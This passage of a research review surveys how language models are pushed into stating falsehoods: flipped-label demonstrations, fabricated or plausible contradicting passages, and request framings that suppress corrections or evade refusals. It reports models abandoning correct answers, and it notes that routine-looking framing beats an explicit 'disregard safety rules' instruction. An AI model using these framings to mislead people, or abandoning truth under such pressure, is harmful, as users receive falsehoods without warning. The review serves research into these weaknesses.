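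With only two labels, every wrong answer is the flipped one, so the two columns add up to 100%. On SST-2, eight demonstrations raised the share of flipped answers from about 10% to 53%, a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds. This is a large effect, but a model that guessed would also flip roughly half its answers. An average near 50% could also come from combining sets of demonstrations that made the model flip every label with sets that made it flip none.

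Tasks with more than two labels help to distinguish imitation from confusion, because a model that had learned the rule should give the flipped label much more often than other wrong labels. On MNLI, the model gave the flipped label about twice as often as the other wrong label. On SNLI, it gave the two wrong labels nearly equally often. On AG News, the flipped label got 20.8%, while the other two wrong labels averaged about 18%. Eight flipped demonstrations therefore seem to have confused the model more than they taught it the rule.

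On the duplicate-question task, flipped demonstrations raised the model's accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. Correct demonstrations did only a little better, at 78.4%. Krishna Kumar suggests that when a model starts out weak, even wrong demonstrations give it useful information about the task. An attacker who uses false examples may therefore help a model that had not understood what the task required.

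Eight demonstrations are also very few. Bigelow and colleagues added a sentiment task to their persona tests, giving the same model up to 128 sentences from financial news with three permuted labels. The model learned to flip the labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it had for the personas. Krishna Kumar's failure with eight is therefore not evidence of a fixed limit in models of this size.

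This success comes from one collection of sentences. Bigelow and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations, so their result does not show how often flipped labels work in general.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found some effect even in smaller models. They compared seven models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: three built on attention, two state-space models and two hybrids. On 16 text datasets, they gave each model between 4 and 32 demonstrations with consistently flipped labels and counted an answer as correct if it matched the flipped label. All seven models scored higher with the demonstrations than without, and the attention models gained the most as the number of demonstrations grew.

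This measure can overstate how well a model learns flipped labels. Without demonstrations, a competent model gives the true label and so scores below chance. If flipped demonstrations only confused the model, its score would still rise towards chance and count as a gain. Only scores well above chance, or a clear preference for the flipped label over the other wrong ones, would show that the model had learned the new labels. The gains alone do not show whether models of this size can learn them.

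### Four earlier lies

A conversation in which the assistant has lied repeatedly seems a more natural demonstration than a list of mislabelled reviews. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues tested such conversations in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026). Their main aim was to edit a model's weights so that it would resist orders to lie, but they also reported results for the unedited models.

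Each conversation began with a system prompt that ordered the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. In one version, four exchanges followed in which the assistant had already lied about other statements. The researchers counted a reply as honest if it matched the same model's answer when asked plainly. They excluded factual questions that the model got wrong without any order to lie.

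The lies had little effect on any of the methods the researchers compared, and they made some small models more honest. OLMo-2-1B's honest rate rose from 50.4% to 65.3%. Falcon3-3B's rose from 80.2% to 83.2%, which could be chance, since rates in the study varied by several points between repeated runs. The researchers suggest that honesty rose because small models copied the format of the earlier answers and then stated their own belief.

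The test is narrow. Both versions contained an order to lie, so the comparison shows that four lies added nothing to the order, but not how the lies would work alone. Four is also far from "many", despite the test's name. Because each statement was either true or false, OLMo's starting rate of 50.4% is about what guessing would produce. Some of its improvement may have come from answering more coherently once it had examples to imitate, rather than from becoming more willing to tell the truth.

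An earlier lie had more effect when it concerned the same question. In a separate experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues placed a false answer in the model's own previous turn and then asked the question again. Four unedited models answered honestly 5 to 26 percentage points less often than in single-turn formats that ordered them to lie. Falcon3-3B's honest rate fell the most, from 84.7% to 58.4%. A false answer to the same question is closer to a target claim than to a pattern demonstration. The two experiments used different questions and partly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

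### Number, consistency or a rule

Lengthening a list does not guarantee success if nothing connects its wrong answers, as GPT-4's 1,024 false sums show. Halawi and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by keeping the number of demonstrations at 40 and changing how GPT-J's labels were wrong. Compared with correct labels, accuracy fell as follows:

- by 28 points when every label was wrong by the same rule
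- by 15 points when the labels were random
- by 12 points when half were correct and half followed the wrong rule

The prompts with a consistent rule did roughly twice the damage, but the three kinds of prompt also contained different numbers of false labels. Half of the labels in the last kind were false by design, and random labels are right about half the time when there are only two to choose from. Those two kinds had about half as many false labels and did about half as much damage, so the number of false labels alone could explain the difference. A fair test would make every label wrong in both prompts, with the labels following a rule in one and random in the other.

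GPT-J's growing preference for the label the rule assigned is better evidence that consistency matters. Unlike random errors, consistent errors also give an attacker some control over which falsehood the model states.

Mixing in true answers weakens the attack. Wang and colleagues varied the share of correct demonstrations and scored the models against the true answers. Adding demonstrations reduced accuracy when none or a quarter of them were correct, but improved it for most of the models when three-quarters were correct. Most of the change came within the first eight demonstrations, so an attacker who mixes in true answers to look credible could not expect to make up for the weaker attack with a longer list.

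On this evidence, consistency matters most. When the demonstrations are consistent, their number determines how closely the model follows the pattern. That would explain why Llama-3.1-8B did not adopt flipped labels after eight demonstrations but did after many more. These results come from two studies that used different texts, so the number of demonstrations may not be the only reason for the difference.

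Whether the model has to learn a rule is a separate question. Experiments with labels cannot answer it well, because a model can follow a consistent mislabelling by copying. A list of false capitals would be a better test, because it rules out copying. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the share of correct answers came closest to this, since 17 of its tasks tested recalled facts such as countries' capitals. But it recorded only whether the model chose the true answer. It therefore shows that false demonstrations can make a model choose "Canberra" less often as Australia's capital, but not how often a well-chosen list would make it answer "Sydney".

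## Are facts the model is unsure of easier to overturn?

An attacker can choose which fact to attack, and a target claim should succeed more often when the model is unsure of the truth. If the model already gives the false answer a fairly high probability, a small increase can be enough to change its response. Most experiments support this, but raw success rates exaggerate the effect, and in some settings it almost disappears. Nearly all the experiments used target claims, so they don't show whether uncertainty also makes a model more vulnerable to a list of false answers to other questions.

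### Four kinds of uncertain question

Researchers call a question "ambiguous" or "uncertain" in four quite different situations.

| Situation | Example | Effect of a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| The model barely learned the fact | The director of a forgotten film | It displaces a weak memory or a guess |
| The fact changes over time | The current prime minister of a country | It competes with several answers that were once true |
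| More than one answer is defensible | The commonest occupation in a village that two sources describe differently | It may only move the model from one acceptable answer to another |
| The event came after the training data ended | The score in last week's match | The model has no true answer to give up |

A model can also be confident about a question that people dispute, or about a film that barely appeared in its training data. Such cases therefore overlap only partly with uncertainty as used so far, which means a spread of probability over several answers.

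### How researchers measure uncertainty

The most direct measure of how sure a model is of a fact is the probability that it gives its own answer before it sees any passage. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) averages this probability over the word fragments in the answer. Some services don't reveal probabilities, so researchers may instead ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers by meaning and computing −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten identical answers give zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

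A third approach estimates how often the fact appeared in the model's training data, without using the model's answers. Researchers count how often the subject and the answer occur close together in the training text, or use the number of people who read the subject's Wikipedia page as a rough substitute.

These measures often disagree. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% but was right only 23% of the time. GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 50% for sports records and 85% for people's names, yet it was right more often about the records (63% against 45%). So an attacker who picked the questions with the lowest-probability answers would not reliably find the ones the model knew least about. *LUMOS* (2026) treats exposure in training, accuracy, probability and consistency as separate aspects of what a model knows.

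Researchers have to measure the model's uncertainty before the attack, whichever measure they use, because a model that looks confident afterwards may have been unsure at the start. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading passages can turn correct answers into wrong ones that the model gives with high certainty.

### The evidence that weak knowledge gives way

Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages, Olympic records and place names. They then asked each question again with a passage in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. When a model's first answer was right and the passage was wrong, the model switched to the passage's answer in 31% to 63% of cases. Claude Opus had the lowest rate and GPT-3.5 the highest, while GPT-4o switched in 61% of cases.

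Probabilities were available for three of the models, and in all six subjects those models followed the passage less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability. For every 10-point increase in probability, the rate of following fell by 1 to 4.5 points. Even the steepest slope is modest, implying that a model certain of its answer would follow the passage about 45 points less often than one that gave its answer almost no probability.

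The size of the error also mattered. GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30. Because it was unsure, it accepted passages giving either the correct 30 mg or a wrong but plausible 45 mg. It kept to 20 when the passage said 3, 12 or 300.

Earlier models showed a similar but weaker relation. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested six Pythia models on 122 types of question, such as the official language of a country. Half of the names in the questions were real and half were invented. They measured the effect of an added sentence c on the answer to a question q with a persuasion score,

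ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where a runs over the possible answers and p(a | q) is an answer's usual probability, averaged over the sentences that might have been added. The score is zero if the sentence changes nothing. The average score over all the sentences is the question's susceptibility.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The gap generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Among real names, susceptibility fell as the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though only weakly (rank correlation −0.23). The upper limit of susceptibility showed a clearer pattern, as rare facts ranged from very stable to very easily changed, while common ones were seldom easily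 changed.

These results support the idea that facts a model knows less well are easier to overturn, with two reservations. A model doesn't have to give up a true belief to accept a sentence about an invented person, so the comparison with invented names provides little evidence about overturning facts. The score also measures any change in the answers, including changes that don't favour the falsehood. A passage that moves "Canberra" from 99% to 50% and "Sydney" from 1% to 50% scores 1.61, although the model is still undecided. One that moves an unsure model from 60% "Canberra" to 95% "Sydney" fully succeeds but scores only 0.70. The score therefore tends to understate how easily an attacker can exploit doubt.

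*When to Trust Context* (2025) tested this more directly. It sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers, then gave the model passages with increasingly large errors. For facts the model knew well, it soon began to reject the passages. For weakly known and unknown facts, it agreed with the passages more than 70% of the time even when the errors were extreme.

*JevOut* (2026) searched for natural-sounding additions that would change a model's decisions from right to wrong. In the main system tested, it overturned the most confident decisions less often than the rest, but still overturned many of them.

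### Exposure against consistency

A model can be sure of a fact because the fact appeared often in its training data or because every source gave the same answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* measures these separately. It measures exposure, which it calls "strength", by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month. It measures consistency, which it calls "uniqueness", by how rarely editors changed the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Across 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, the two measures were uncorrelated (r = −0.002).

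For each question, the study gave five models a sentence containing a false answer, in three settings. In the first, the sentence came before the question. In the second, the model had already answered, and the user said that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer for the least-read and most-read thirds of the subjects.

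| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / famous | After the model had answered: obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge: obscure / famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 12% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 12% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% / 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 77% / 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 56% / 27% |

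With the sentence alone, an attacker would gain almost nothing by choosing obscure facts, except against Llama, because the other models followed the sentence nearly every time. Doubt mattered when something made the models resist, such as having already answered. In that case, the gap between obscure and famous facts was 21 to 31 percentage points in every model except Gemini. Llama's gap was the largest in percentage points, but Claude's and GPT-5.5's were larger in log-odds (about 2, compared with 1.5 for Llama) because their rates for obscure facts were close to 100%.

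In this second setting, each one-unit increase in log-readership lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The result for Gemini lost statistical significance when the analysis treated answers that matched neither side as a separate outcome. When the study pooled the models and included both readership and the number of edits, readership had a clear effect (coefficient −0.92) but the number of edits did not (+0.02, p = 0.89). The pooled coefficient for readership is about twice as large as those for single models, perhaps because the two analyses used logarithms with different bases.

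The study attributes the resistance in the second setting to the model having committed to an answer. Telling Claude and GPT-5.5 their earlier answers in a single message had little effect. But only the two-turn version announced that a source disagreed, which could itself have prompted the model to check the claim, so the design can't separate the two explanations.

For facts that change, consistency may matter more than exposure, with less consistent facts being harder to overturn. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) compared stable facts with changing and disputed ones and found that passages moved the models' answers most on the stable facts. The number of edits was the best predictor of resistance, and semantic entropy was usually the worst. *Three Regimes* quotes the correlations with persuasion as −0.27 for edits, −0.10 for popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy. More edits went with more resistance,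 the opposite of what one would expect if inconsistent training data made a model easy to persuade.

*Three Regimes* suggests that a model's resistance depends on exposure for stable facts and on consistency for changing ones. It tested only the claim about stable facts, and DYNAMICQA's result contradicts the claim about changing ones unless "consistency" is taken to reduce resistance. Scoring may explain part of the conflict. If DYNAMICQA's persuasion score resembles Du and colleagues', it would rise more when a firm answer is unsettled than when a doubtful one is replaced. *Three Regimes* also counted edits to a subject's whole entry, so a frequently edited entry could contain a fact that nobody had ever changed.

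### Plausible passages

How easily a fact is overturned may also depend on how believable the contradicting passage is. In *Task Matters*, a study they extended to GPT-5.2, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the passage's plausibility together with the instruction. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers and found which one each model favoured. A plausible contradiction gave another acceptable answer. For example, when a model favoured debris from an asteroid impact as the cause of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

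When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its favoured answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. The open models followed the same pattern. Adding an explanation of why the rival answer was right made the passage even harder to ignore, lowering Qwen2.5-14B's score from 25.7% to 4.1%. Wording the instruction more forcefully helped little. With plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B scored 15% under a neutral instruction and 23% under a strict one.

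The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, didn't fully control the models either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages it agreed with. *Three Regimes* found that all five of its models followed the document essentially every time under that instruction. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6% of the time. The documents in *Three Regimes* were single sentences containing a name to copy, whereas Sun and colleagues used fuller passages and had the model explain itself before choosing from four options. A short, bare assertion may be easier both to copy and to disregard.

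It is hard to judge how serious GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% is, because both answers to each question were acceptable. A model that switched had disobeyed the instruction without clearly stating a falsehood. The questions were also not uncertain in the usual sense, since Sun and colleagues kept only those on which the model endorsed one answer under several wordings and rejected the other. The result shows that a plausible passage can change the answer of a model that had been consistent, at least when the alternative is also acceptable.

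In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived 4,800 test cases from news articles. The claims were all false, in three grades from blatant falsehoods to subtle distortions. Models rated each claim's credibility from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe) with no evidence, with crude fabricated evidence, and with fabricated evidence designed to be hard to disprove. The table shows GPT-5's average ratings.

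| | Blatant falsehoods | Partly accurate claims | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Crude evidence | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Hard-to-disprove evidence | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Rise from no evidence, in points | 1.67 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| Rise in per cent | 140% | 115% | 102% |

Crude evidence barely moved GPT-5 and sometimes made it more sceptical. The better evidence raised ratings for partly accurate claims and subtle distortions above the midpoint of 3, and a single piece of it produced most of the effect. Across all the models, ratings rose by an average of 93%. Qwen-turbo was more easily persuaded when it reasoned before answering. The fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 38% of Qwen2.5-72B's across 800 requests.

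The percentages can mislead because the scale starts at 1, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100% and a rise from 3 to 4 as only 33%. GPT-5's ratings rose most in percentage terms on the blatant falsehoods, which it had been best at rejecting, but rose slightly more in points on the subtle distortions. Much of the difference in the final ratings therefore existed before the attack, and much of the rest of this literature has the same problem.

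### Subtracting the errors a model makes anyway

A model that is unsure of a fact will sometimes state the target falsehood without any attack. Counting those answers as successful attacks makes uncertain facts look more vulnerable than they are. The invented example below compares 100 obscure facts with 100 well-known ones. Each question has one target falsehood, and the model answers each question once with a passage that states the falsehood and once without the passage.

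| | Obscure facts | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no passage | 50 | 98 |
| Target falsehood, no passage | 30 | 1 |
| Some other wrong answer, no passage | 20 | 1 |
| Target falsehood, with the passage | 70 | 40 |
| Extra falsehoods due to the passage | 40 | 39 |
| Right answers that became the falsehood | 30 of 50 (60%) | 39 of 98 (40%) |
| Change in log-odds of the falsehood | +1.7 | +4.2 |

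Whether obscure facts are easier to overturn depends on the measure. The attack's raw success rate was 70% for obscure facts and 40% for well-known ones, but most of that gap was already present at baseline, and the attack added almost the same number of falsehoods to each group. It shifted the log-odds much more for well-known facts, but overturned a larger share of the right answers about obscure ones.

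All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. An attacker who wants as many extra false answers as possible has no reason to prefer obscure facts here. To find out whether correct but uncertain knowledge is easier to overturn, researchers should look at the share of right answers that changed. Even that share can be too high, because if the model had been guessing, it would have changed some right answers to the falsehood when asked again without the passage. Researchers should therefore ask twice without the passage and subtract those changes too.

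Wu and colleagues' rates of 31% to 63% avoid the largest error because they cover only questions that the model had answered correctly. The gaps in *Three Regimes* are harder to interpret because, without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. In many cases, the false sentence must have replaced one wrong answer with another. The false answers were other names of the right type, chosen at random, which the models would rarely have given unprompted, so the baseline rate of those answers is probably low.

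When a single message reminded Llama of its earlier answer and then contradicted it, Llama followed the false sentence in 83% of cases where its answer had been wrong and 57% of cases where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference. At least for Llama, then, obscure facts appear easier to overturn partly because wrong answers are easier to replace.

*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how often five models accepted nine groups of false claims about wind energy, first with no context, as a baseline, and then after reading material on other subjects. Acceptance rose in every model, by roughly 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. The study also tested matching true statements to check whether the material simply made models more agreeable. The material raised acceptance of the false claims by 14 points more than acceptance of the true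 ones.

### Whether yielding is an error

The other material in that study did not state the false claims or give evidence for them, so the shift was clearly a mistake. It is less clear whether a model is wrong to change its answer because a plausible passage contradicts that answer.

One reason to call this a failure is that the model often had the right answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was correct and the passage was false, it switched to the false answer 61% of the time, leaving the user worse off. Some models also followed false statements about famous subjects as readily as those about obscure ones, which suggests that they weren't weighing the passage against what they knew. Better resistance is possible, since Claude Opus gave up correct answers about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted correct passages just as often when its own answer was wrong.

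The same openness to passages also lets models correct their errors. When the passage was right and the model was wrong, all six models tested by Wu and colleagues adopted the passage's answer in 79% to 90% of cases. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time without a passage and 97% of the time with a correct one. A model that ignored passages would not be misled by false ones, but it would rarely answer such questions correctly.

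Making a model resist false passages can also make it reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that kept the model's own answer whenever its probability ranked higher than that of the answer given with the passage. The rule cut GPT-4o's switches from correct to wrong answers by about two-thirds, but quadrupled the cases in which the model stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct passage. Overall accuracy still rose from 62% to 75%, but the test had far more false passages than a search engine would normally return. If most passages were accurate, the same rule could reduce accuracy.

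Bayes' rule can help separate reasonable yielding from error. Suppose only two answers are possible and a passage comes from a kind of source that is right nine times in ten. The passage then multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by nine. If a model is 60% sure of Canberra and the passage says Sydney, the odds for Sydney rise from 40:60 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%, and the model should switch. If the model is 99% sure of Canberra, the probability of Sydney rises only to about 8%, and the model should keep its answer. A model that yielded more often on uncertain facts would therefore be doing what an ideal reader would do.

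On this view, the high success rates on obscure facts are weak evidence of a flaw. The near-100% rates on famous facts are stronger evidence, provided that the model was certain of those facts and the user wanted the truth rather than the document's answer. In *Three Regimes*, the user only placed a sentence before a question, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer from the sentence. Wan and colleagues asked models to judge claims in light of the supplied evidence, 89.5% of which human experts found credible, so it was partly natural for the models to rate the claims higher. Only a comparison with true claims supported by equally good evidence could show how much of the increase was due to gullibility.

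A model can also repeat a false claim without stating it as fact. If it is unsure who directed a film, it can say that the document names a particular person and that it can't confirm this. That reply would warn the user, but *Three Regimes* would score it as following the document, because the study checked only whether the false name appeared in the reply. Its rates therefore don't show how often an unsure model repeats a falsehood without warning the user.

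## Can the framing of a request switch off correction or refusal?

Ordinary instructions about length and style can stop a model from correcting a false claim, but they don't necessarily stop it from refusing a harmful request, because refusal and correction are different trained behaviours. Refusing requires the model to recognise that a request is of a forbidden kind, while correcting requires it to recall a fact, notice that the prompt contradicts it, and interrupt the task to say so. A request for a caption about "Sydney, the capital of Australia" contains nothing to refuse, so a model that had learned only to refuse would write the caption.

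Researchers have tested five broad kinds of framing, and many prompts combine several.

| Framing | What the prompt does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded task | Asks for a piece of work that relies on the claim | A short caption about Sydney's life as the capital |
| Presupposition | Mentions the claim in passing and asks about something else | How many people live in Sydney, the capital of Australia? |
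| Fiction or role | Sets the request in a story or gives the model a character to play | A teacher in a play explains why Sydney is the capital |
| Authority | Credits the claim, or permission for the request, to a trusted source | An atlas supposedly names Sydney |
| Continuation | Shows a text and asks the model to carry on in the same manner | A half-finished quiz with false answers |

### False premises in routine tasks

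Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false premises. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested defences against many-shot attacks.) One premise was that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008, when it actually did so in 2012. Even the plain version of each premise was a small task, such as describing the car's features at its 2008 launch. The framed versions added a mix of details: who the user was, the format and length of the text, and a hint or order to leave out comments.

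Each model received the plain version once and up to ten framed versions. The researchers counted a correction as suppressed if the model corrected the plain version but fully complied with at least one framed version, treating the falsehood as fact without hedging. In a separate test, each model received every premise once with all parts of the framing combined.

| Model | Corrected the plain version | Correction suppressed in at least one of up to ten framed versions | Fully complied with one combined framing |
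|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The suppression rates for the other three models were 47.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 46.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

These rates are high partly because each model had up to ten chances to fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At Claude's rate of 4% per attempt, that gives 34% for ten attempts, close to the observed 31%. The plain version was tried only once, so a fair comparison would have tried ten rewordings of it too. The rates for a single combined framing better indicate how often an ordinary user would be misled, and they are still high for four of the five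 models in the table.

Chen and colleagues also added the parts of the framing one at a time. Averaged over six models, details about the user and their purpose raised full compliance by 0.4 percentage points, a length limit by 8.9, and a hint to leave out extra material by 10.1. The complete framing raised it by 32.6 points.

A length limit could increase compliance by leaving no room for a correction. That may explain why GPT-5.1 complied with 18.3% of the premises under a 50-word limit, but only 11.7% under a 3,000-word limit and 11.3% with no limit. It can't explain why Gemini complied more often under a 3,000-word limit (39.5%) than under a 50-word limit (29.3%) or with no limit (14.7%). For Gemini, a limit may just make the request look more like a task to complete.

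### Wording that sets off a refusal

Another part of the same study provides the best evidence that refusal and correction respond to different cues. The researchers made the instruction to leave out comments gradually more explicit, and in the last version told the model to disregard its safety rules. The table shows how often each model fully complied.

| Instruction added to the task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
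|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| Hints that nothing extra is wanted | 29.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Also says the basics need no checking | 84.0% | 61.0% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| Asks for text ready to publish | 89.7% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| Forbids caveats | 97.3% | 90.0% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| Openly tells the model to disregard safety rules | 75.3% | 38.0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |

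The openly adversarial instruction worked less well than the ban on caveats in every model, and in GPT-5.1 and Grok it cut compliance by more than half. Chen and colleagues suggest that it triggered refusals learned in safety training, which incidentally protected the user from the falsehood. An attacker who wants a false statement would therefore do better to make the request look routine.

The scoring counted an outright refusal as a correction, so the figures don't show how many of these replies named the error. The last instruction may have triggered refusal rather than better fact-checking. The example prompts also differ in other ways, such as whether the user claims to be an academic, so how explicit the instruction is may not explain every change in the table.

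The comparison shows that wording which triggers refusals can reduce compliance with a falsehood. Because the study contained no harmful requests, it does not show whether a model would still correct falsehoods under a framing that defeats refusal.

### Whether the model had noticed the error

Chen and colleagues argue that the models detected the errors but did not correct them. They examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in the plain version but not in a framed one. The model's internal states at the words of the false claim were almost identical in the two versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the states point in exactly the same direction). The model also assigned those words about the same probability in both.

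This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model processes text from left to right, and in the study's examples most of the framing comes after the claim, too late to change the model's internal states at the claim. And because the study compared two copies of the same falsehood, it can't separate surprise caused by a false statement from surprise caused by unusual wording.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's states on the plain and framed versions and added this vector at a middle layer. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the framed premises, up from none. In a separate comparison, the correction rate was 50% with the same method and 10% with a random vector. The model evidently still had much of its ability to correct, but the vector also lowered its accuracy on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%. Telling the model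 to check the facts restored 20.5% of the corrections.

"Knowing" is too strong a word for some of the premises, because the plain version counted as corrected even if the model said only that it could not verify the claim. A model may question a product it doesn't recognize without knowing that the product doesn't exist. Qwen3.5-9B fully complied with 68.4% of the premises about invented product versions, compared with 28.2% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person or cause.

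### Presupposed falsehoods

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested a smaller set of framings on Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text. They combined each of 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood, and Minerva answered 29 of the 125 resulting prompts wrongly.

| How the prompt introduced the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
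|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 |
| Appealed to a consensus | 4 |
| Cited an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it may not be due to presupposition alone. One of the presupposing prompts asked how many people live in "London, capital of France". The other framings stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, which invited the model to correct it. Davide and Collovà say at one point that only the way of asserting the falsehood varied, but the question changed too. A test could separate the effect of presupposition from that of the question by stating openly that London is the capital of France and then asking how many people live in London.

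The scoring may also have favoured the other framings. The study counted a reply as correct if it named the true answer, in this case Paris. A model asked for the capital of France has to name a city, whereas a model asked for London's population can answer without mentioning France. Such a reply fails to correct the user, but it does not assert that London is the capital of France.

Merely presupposing a false claim does not stop every model from correcting it. The plain premises in Chen and colleagues' study were mostly presuppositions too, and all eight models corrected at least 80% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size as Minerva, corrected 96.3%. The gap between these two models must come from something other than size, perhaps training, the choice of facts or the scoring.

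Davide and Collovà then applied the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger had used on Qwen3-8B, to Minerva. For 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the true answer ranked among the top ten words somewhere in the later layers. But a prompt that mentions the capital of France might raise the ranking of "Paris" by association, so a high ranking for the true answer does not show that the model had detected the error.

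They tested this by removing the direction associated with the false answer from the model's states while it wrote. That corrected 11 of the 25 replies and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the direction of the true answer changed 12 replies but also corrected none. The falsehood in the prompt was therefore preventing the correction in at least some cases. Eighteen of the 25 replies came from presuppositions, so the test provides little evidence about the other framings.

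### Text presented for continuation

A continuation framing doesn't need to make any claim about the question. Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, reported that a few examples of bad behaviour on one topic can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first saw it in models they had fine-tuned. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the paper, Afonin and colleagues attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

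"Following the context" could mean several things, so Liu and colleagues kept the harmful text fixed and changed only its presentation. As described earlier, reckless advice affected Gemini when presented as an assistant's answers but hardly at all when presented as documents. The question-and-answer layout did not explain this difference. The same exchanges had no effect when the prompt labelled them as bad examples or as other people's cases.

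Explicitly asking the model to continue in the same manner raised the rate of misaligned replies from 3.9% to 52.3% when the financial advice appeared as a log of an assistant's answers. When the advice appeared as documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68.0%.

The request to continue was not sufficient either. On a stricter set of unrelated questions, Liu and colleagues crossed it with safe advice of the same length:

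| Text in the prompt | Request to continue | Misaligned replies, finance | Misaligned replies, sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Reckless advice | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe advice | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also produce the results in the table. A model that does what it is told will imitate good or bad behaviour on request. The extent of the imitation is still surprising, because the questions had nothing to do with finance or sport.

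A developer's system prompt can counteract an attacker's framing. With no system prompt, two continuation attacks, one backed by a false claim of authority, produced misaligned replies 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. When a system prompt labelled the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four tests, each with 105 replies. However, nobody had designed the attacks to get around that system prompt.

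The study also tested false beliefs in place of reckless advice. They also produced more misaligned replies when presented as the assistant's answers than as documents, by 16.4 percentage points in Gemini. But the study measured misaligned conduct on other topics, so the result doesn't show that a continuation framing makes a model repeat a particular falsehood.

### Answers that evade refusal but are useless

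Attackers have used fiction, roles, appeals to authority and many other framings to obtain forbidden answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two explanations from 2023 for why such attacks work. One is that a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is that a request can take a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. Under either explanation, a model that does not refuse may still give a poor answer.

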